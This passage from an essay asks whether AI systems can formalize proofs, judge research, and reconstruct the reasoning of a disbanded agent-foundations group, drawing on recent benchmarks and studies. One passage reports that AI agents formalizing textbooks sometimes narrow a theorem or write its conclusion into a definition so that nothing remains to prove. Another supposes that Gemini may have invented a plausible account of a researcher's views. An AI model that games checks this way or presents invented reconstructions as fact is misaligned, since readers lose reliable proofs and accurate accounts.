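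Gauss had just formalized a similar proof, and experts had quickly accepted Viazovska's work. Giving an AI system only Freedman's 1982 paper would be a harder test, because most people who tried to learn his proof from it failed. Still, Gauss took two weeks to do a kind of work that can take people years. If a proof is correct and reasonably complete, later readers may no longer need its author to supply the missing steps.

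Hariharan's team had worked on the project for two years and had planned to make part of it an undergraduate's thesis. The mathematicians got their checked proof sooner, but a student lost a chance to learn the argument by formalizing it.

### What a checked proof leaves out

AI systems can now formalize whole books. In *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues (2026) used thousands of AI agents to turn material from 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 definitions and theorems in Lean. Lean's main library still had large gaps in May 2026, for example in differential geometry, so researchers in those subjects would first have to formalize a lot of background.

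Lean can't check whether a definition matches what the textbook's author meant. An agent may prove a theorem for one family of groups when the book states it for all groups, or write the conclusion into a definition so that nothing remains to prove. Rammal and colleagues had three AI judges compare each statement with the book to catch these errors.

This limitation matters more in agent foundations, where choosing the definitions is the hard part. Formalizing the theorems about trusting successors would help newcomers because it would require stating every assumption. But Lean would accept the theorem that Demski and colleagues called "not very satisfying", just as it would accept the one closest to what they wanted. Similarly, Gauss's code shows that Viazovska's function works, but not how she came to look for it where she did.

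Nie and colleagues have begun using AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups. Testa (2026) estimated in March, in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project*, that the proof fills 10,000 to 20,000 pages, compared with 5,000 to 10,000 for everything in Lean's main library.

In a project this large, new proofs have to build on earlier ones, but Testa complained that AI-written proofs were long, narrow and almost impossible to reuse. Mathematicians make their work reusable by choosing good lemmas, intermediate results that help prove many others. Testa called this "still more of an art than an automated process". AI systems have improved since March, so the complaint about quality may be out of date. But confirming in Lean that a lemma is true doesn't show whether it was worth stating.

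Testa also recommends keeping old versions of the plan for a formalization, because they show what worked and what failed and developers can train AI systems on them. A theory group could keep its discarded definitions for the same reasons.

### Problems with and without a frame

AFFINE's organisers think AI systems excel at solving a problem once somebody has framed it and supplied a clear test of success, but are much worse at framing problems themselves. They expect this gap to grow. Demski, who already has a frame to work in, has said that a recent Claude model lets him "just keep going and keep making progress" in some new sense. If the organisers are right, AI could solve many of a disbanded group's open problems but couldn't replace the group's sense of which problems to pose next.

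*TastyBench*, a forum post from December 2025, uses "research taste" to mean a researcher's judgment when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. It distinguishes choosing a research problem from choosing how to approach it. Most tests so far have measured something closer to the second.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI systems eight research problems, such as selecting training data for a language model. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had at most 40 hours of computing on one chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt on each problem was the standard. If that attempt took 40 hours to reach a score that an AI system reached in 20, the system was twice as efficient.

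On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The models' one clear weakness was in telling real improvements from random variation. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored any smaller improvement, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated an experiment.

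The AI system didn't have to frame these problems itself, because it could see a score after every attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made versions of four problems in which it knew only that a hidden score existed and had to decide what to measure. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the AI systems, because the experts could see their scores.

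Both models lost about half their efficiency without the score, so the newer model kept its lead. It was eight times as efficient as the older one with the score and more than nine times as efficient without it. If AI were improving only at framed problems, the newer model should have lost much of that lead. The result is evidence against the organisers' claim that the gap will grow, but it is weak because somebody else had still chosen the problem and a right answer still existed.

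Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI system classify 540 of the models' final submissions. It found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the result doesn't prove that AI can't go beyond an existing framework. Most of the best work from both groups combined known methods, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip didn't reward anything more adventurous.

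### Judging research proposals

Choosing between proposals is closer to what a theory group does, because nobody can look up the right answer. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score AI-written proposals for experiments. Four researchers scored each set of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the researchers were confident and saw a large difference in quality.

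Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with 77 percent of these choices. The best AI system, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. Two other leading models scored close to 50 percent. These results were published in August, and newer models may do better. All the proposals were for experiments, so the results are little evidence of whether AI can judge a conceptual argument.

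Discussion seems to have helped the researchers. Their estimated agreement was 53 percent before discussion and 68 percent afterwards among the choices they then felt strongly about. Part of the increase came from leaving out the less confident choices. It wasn't just partners persuading each other, because Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people who had been in different discussions. Some disagreements had trivial causes, such as a misread proposal, which conversation can correct. Former members of a theory group who work alone have fewer chances to catch such mistakes.

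AI systems do better when they can learn from thousands of past decisions. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, trained small models to predict the prestige of the journal that published a paper from only the paper's research question and theory. In management research, the best model chose the correct prestige level out of four 59.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.6 percent for a majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members.

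Gong and colleagues describe such judgment as collective tacit knowledge, the kind that Collins thinks people acquire only by taking part in a society. Their results suggest that a model can learn some of it from records alone. However, a journal's prestige is an imperfect measure of an idea's quality. Gong and colleagues also had 4,479 training examples in management, whereas agent foundations has far fewer papers and no comparable ranking of journals. An AI system trained on the preferences of the wider field would also tend to reject agent foundations altogether, since most AI researchers never supported it.

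### Learning one person's standards

A former member could instead supply the examples. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked two PhD researchers to rate 2,000 AI-written ideas each. They trained a separate model on each person's ratings for 320 research questions and tested it on 80 others. When ranking pairs of ideas, one model agreed with its own researcher 77 percent of the time and the other 80 percent. Models trained on AI systems' ratings agreed with the researchers between 46 and 67 percent of the time. But a model trained on the other researcher's ratings agreed about 75 percent of the time, so most of what the models had learned was common to both people.

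Gu and colleagues then used these models to train a small AI system to produce ideas that each researcher would like. One researcher preferred its ideas to those of GPT-4.1, a much older model than today's best, in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did so in 17 of 30. Someone choosing at random would prefer the small system's ideas at least 19 times in 30 about one time in ten.

Few former theorists would want to rate 2,000 ideas. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected just 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms, then tried to predict ten more from each. They scored 0.693 out of 1 on a measure that gives more weight to confident choices. A version given no information about the individual scored 0.680. Across the 70 predictions, that difference amounts to about one correct answer.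 Some researchers made opposite choices between the same proposals, so they had standards of their own, but 15 comparisons captured very little of those standards.

### Checking a reconstruction with its subject

None of these studies compared a model's account of a disbanded group's reasoning with what former members said. In August 2026, a small exchange in the comments on Ngo's retrospective showed why such a test would be useful. Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's 2016 agenda on advanced machine learning, wrote that she was "not anti capabilities", meaning she did not oppose making AI more powerful. She added that she was sceptical of the usual distinction between alignment and capabilities.

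A reader gave Google's Gemini an archive of Taylor's forum posts and asked it to explain her position. Gemini's answer began with her appreciation of intelligence and truth-seeking. It also described her as open to the idea that more intelligent minds would have better values, and cited one of her posts. Both explanations could be true, but only Taylor can say whether Gemini found a deeper reason for her position or made up a plausible story from old posts.

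In the same discussion, someone else said that much of their writing from the 2010s merely repeated other people's opinions, and that they no longer agreed with it. An AI system with only the archive would probably have presented those opinions as the writer's own.

A proper test could adapt the one suggested earlier for newcomers, with former members recording their reasons as well as their verdicts. One AI system would judge the proposals using the group's archive, and an identical system would judge them without it. This comparison is needed because Fan and colleagues found that a general model can predict people's choices quite well without knowing anything about them. If the two systems did equally well, the archive would have added nothing, though both may already have learned from the group's public posts in training.

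The testers should also present each pair of proposals in both orders. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), a test of judgment in research and engineering, found that swapping the order of two options changed many models' answers. Finally, former members could read an unlabelled mix of the AI system's reasons and their colleagues' reasons, and mark the ones they recognised.

### When people stop asking

Even a good AI reconstruction could leave a field with less shared knowledge. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarises an economic model of how this might happen, built by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. In the model, people need both general knowledge of a subject and information about their own situation. They usually learn both at once, which adds to the general knowledge everyone shares. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug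 may post the solution on a public forum.

If an AI system advises people on their own situation, they have less reason to learn for themselves, so they contribute less to shared knowledge. That knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes. If it falls below a certain level, it no longer makes learning worthwhile, and knowledge and effort decline together. Moderately accurate AI can make people better off overall, but very accurate AI can discourage so much learning that it leaves them worse off. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a temporary ban on such AI while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent limit on its accuracy.

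Nobody has shown that this is happening in alignment research, and the model's assumptions may not fit it. AI systems that prove new theorems add to shared knowledge, which makes a collapse less likely in the model, though knowledge still shrinks unless they add a great deal. Some newcomers would never have dared to ask a former MIRI researcher a question, so an AI system's answer may be the only one they get.

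But the mechanism fits how agent foundations has preserved many of its reasons. Bensinger and Demski gave some of those reasons only because readers asked for them in public. If those readers had privately asked an AI system instead, they might have got a plausible answer, and nobody would have known that the real one was missing. According to MIT, larger and better-connected communities are less likely to collapse. Agent foundations is not large, and it has been less well connected since MIRI's team left. A newcomer can reduce the damage by posting the AI system's answer under the original paper and asking its authors what is wrong with it.
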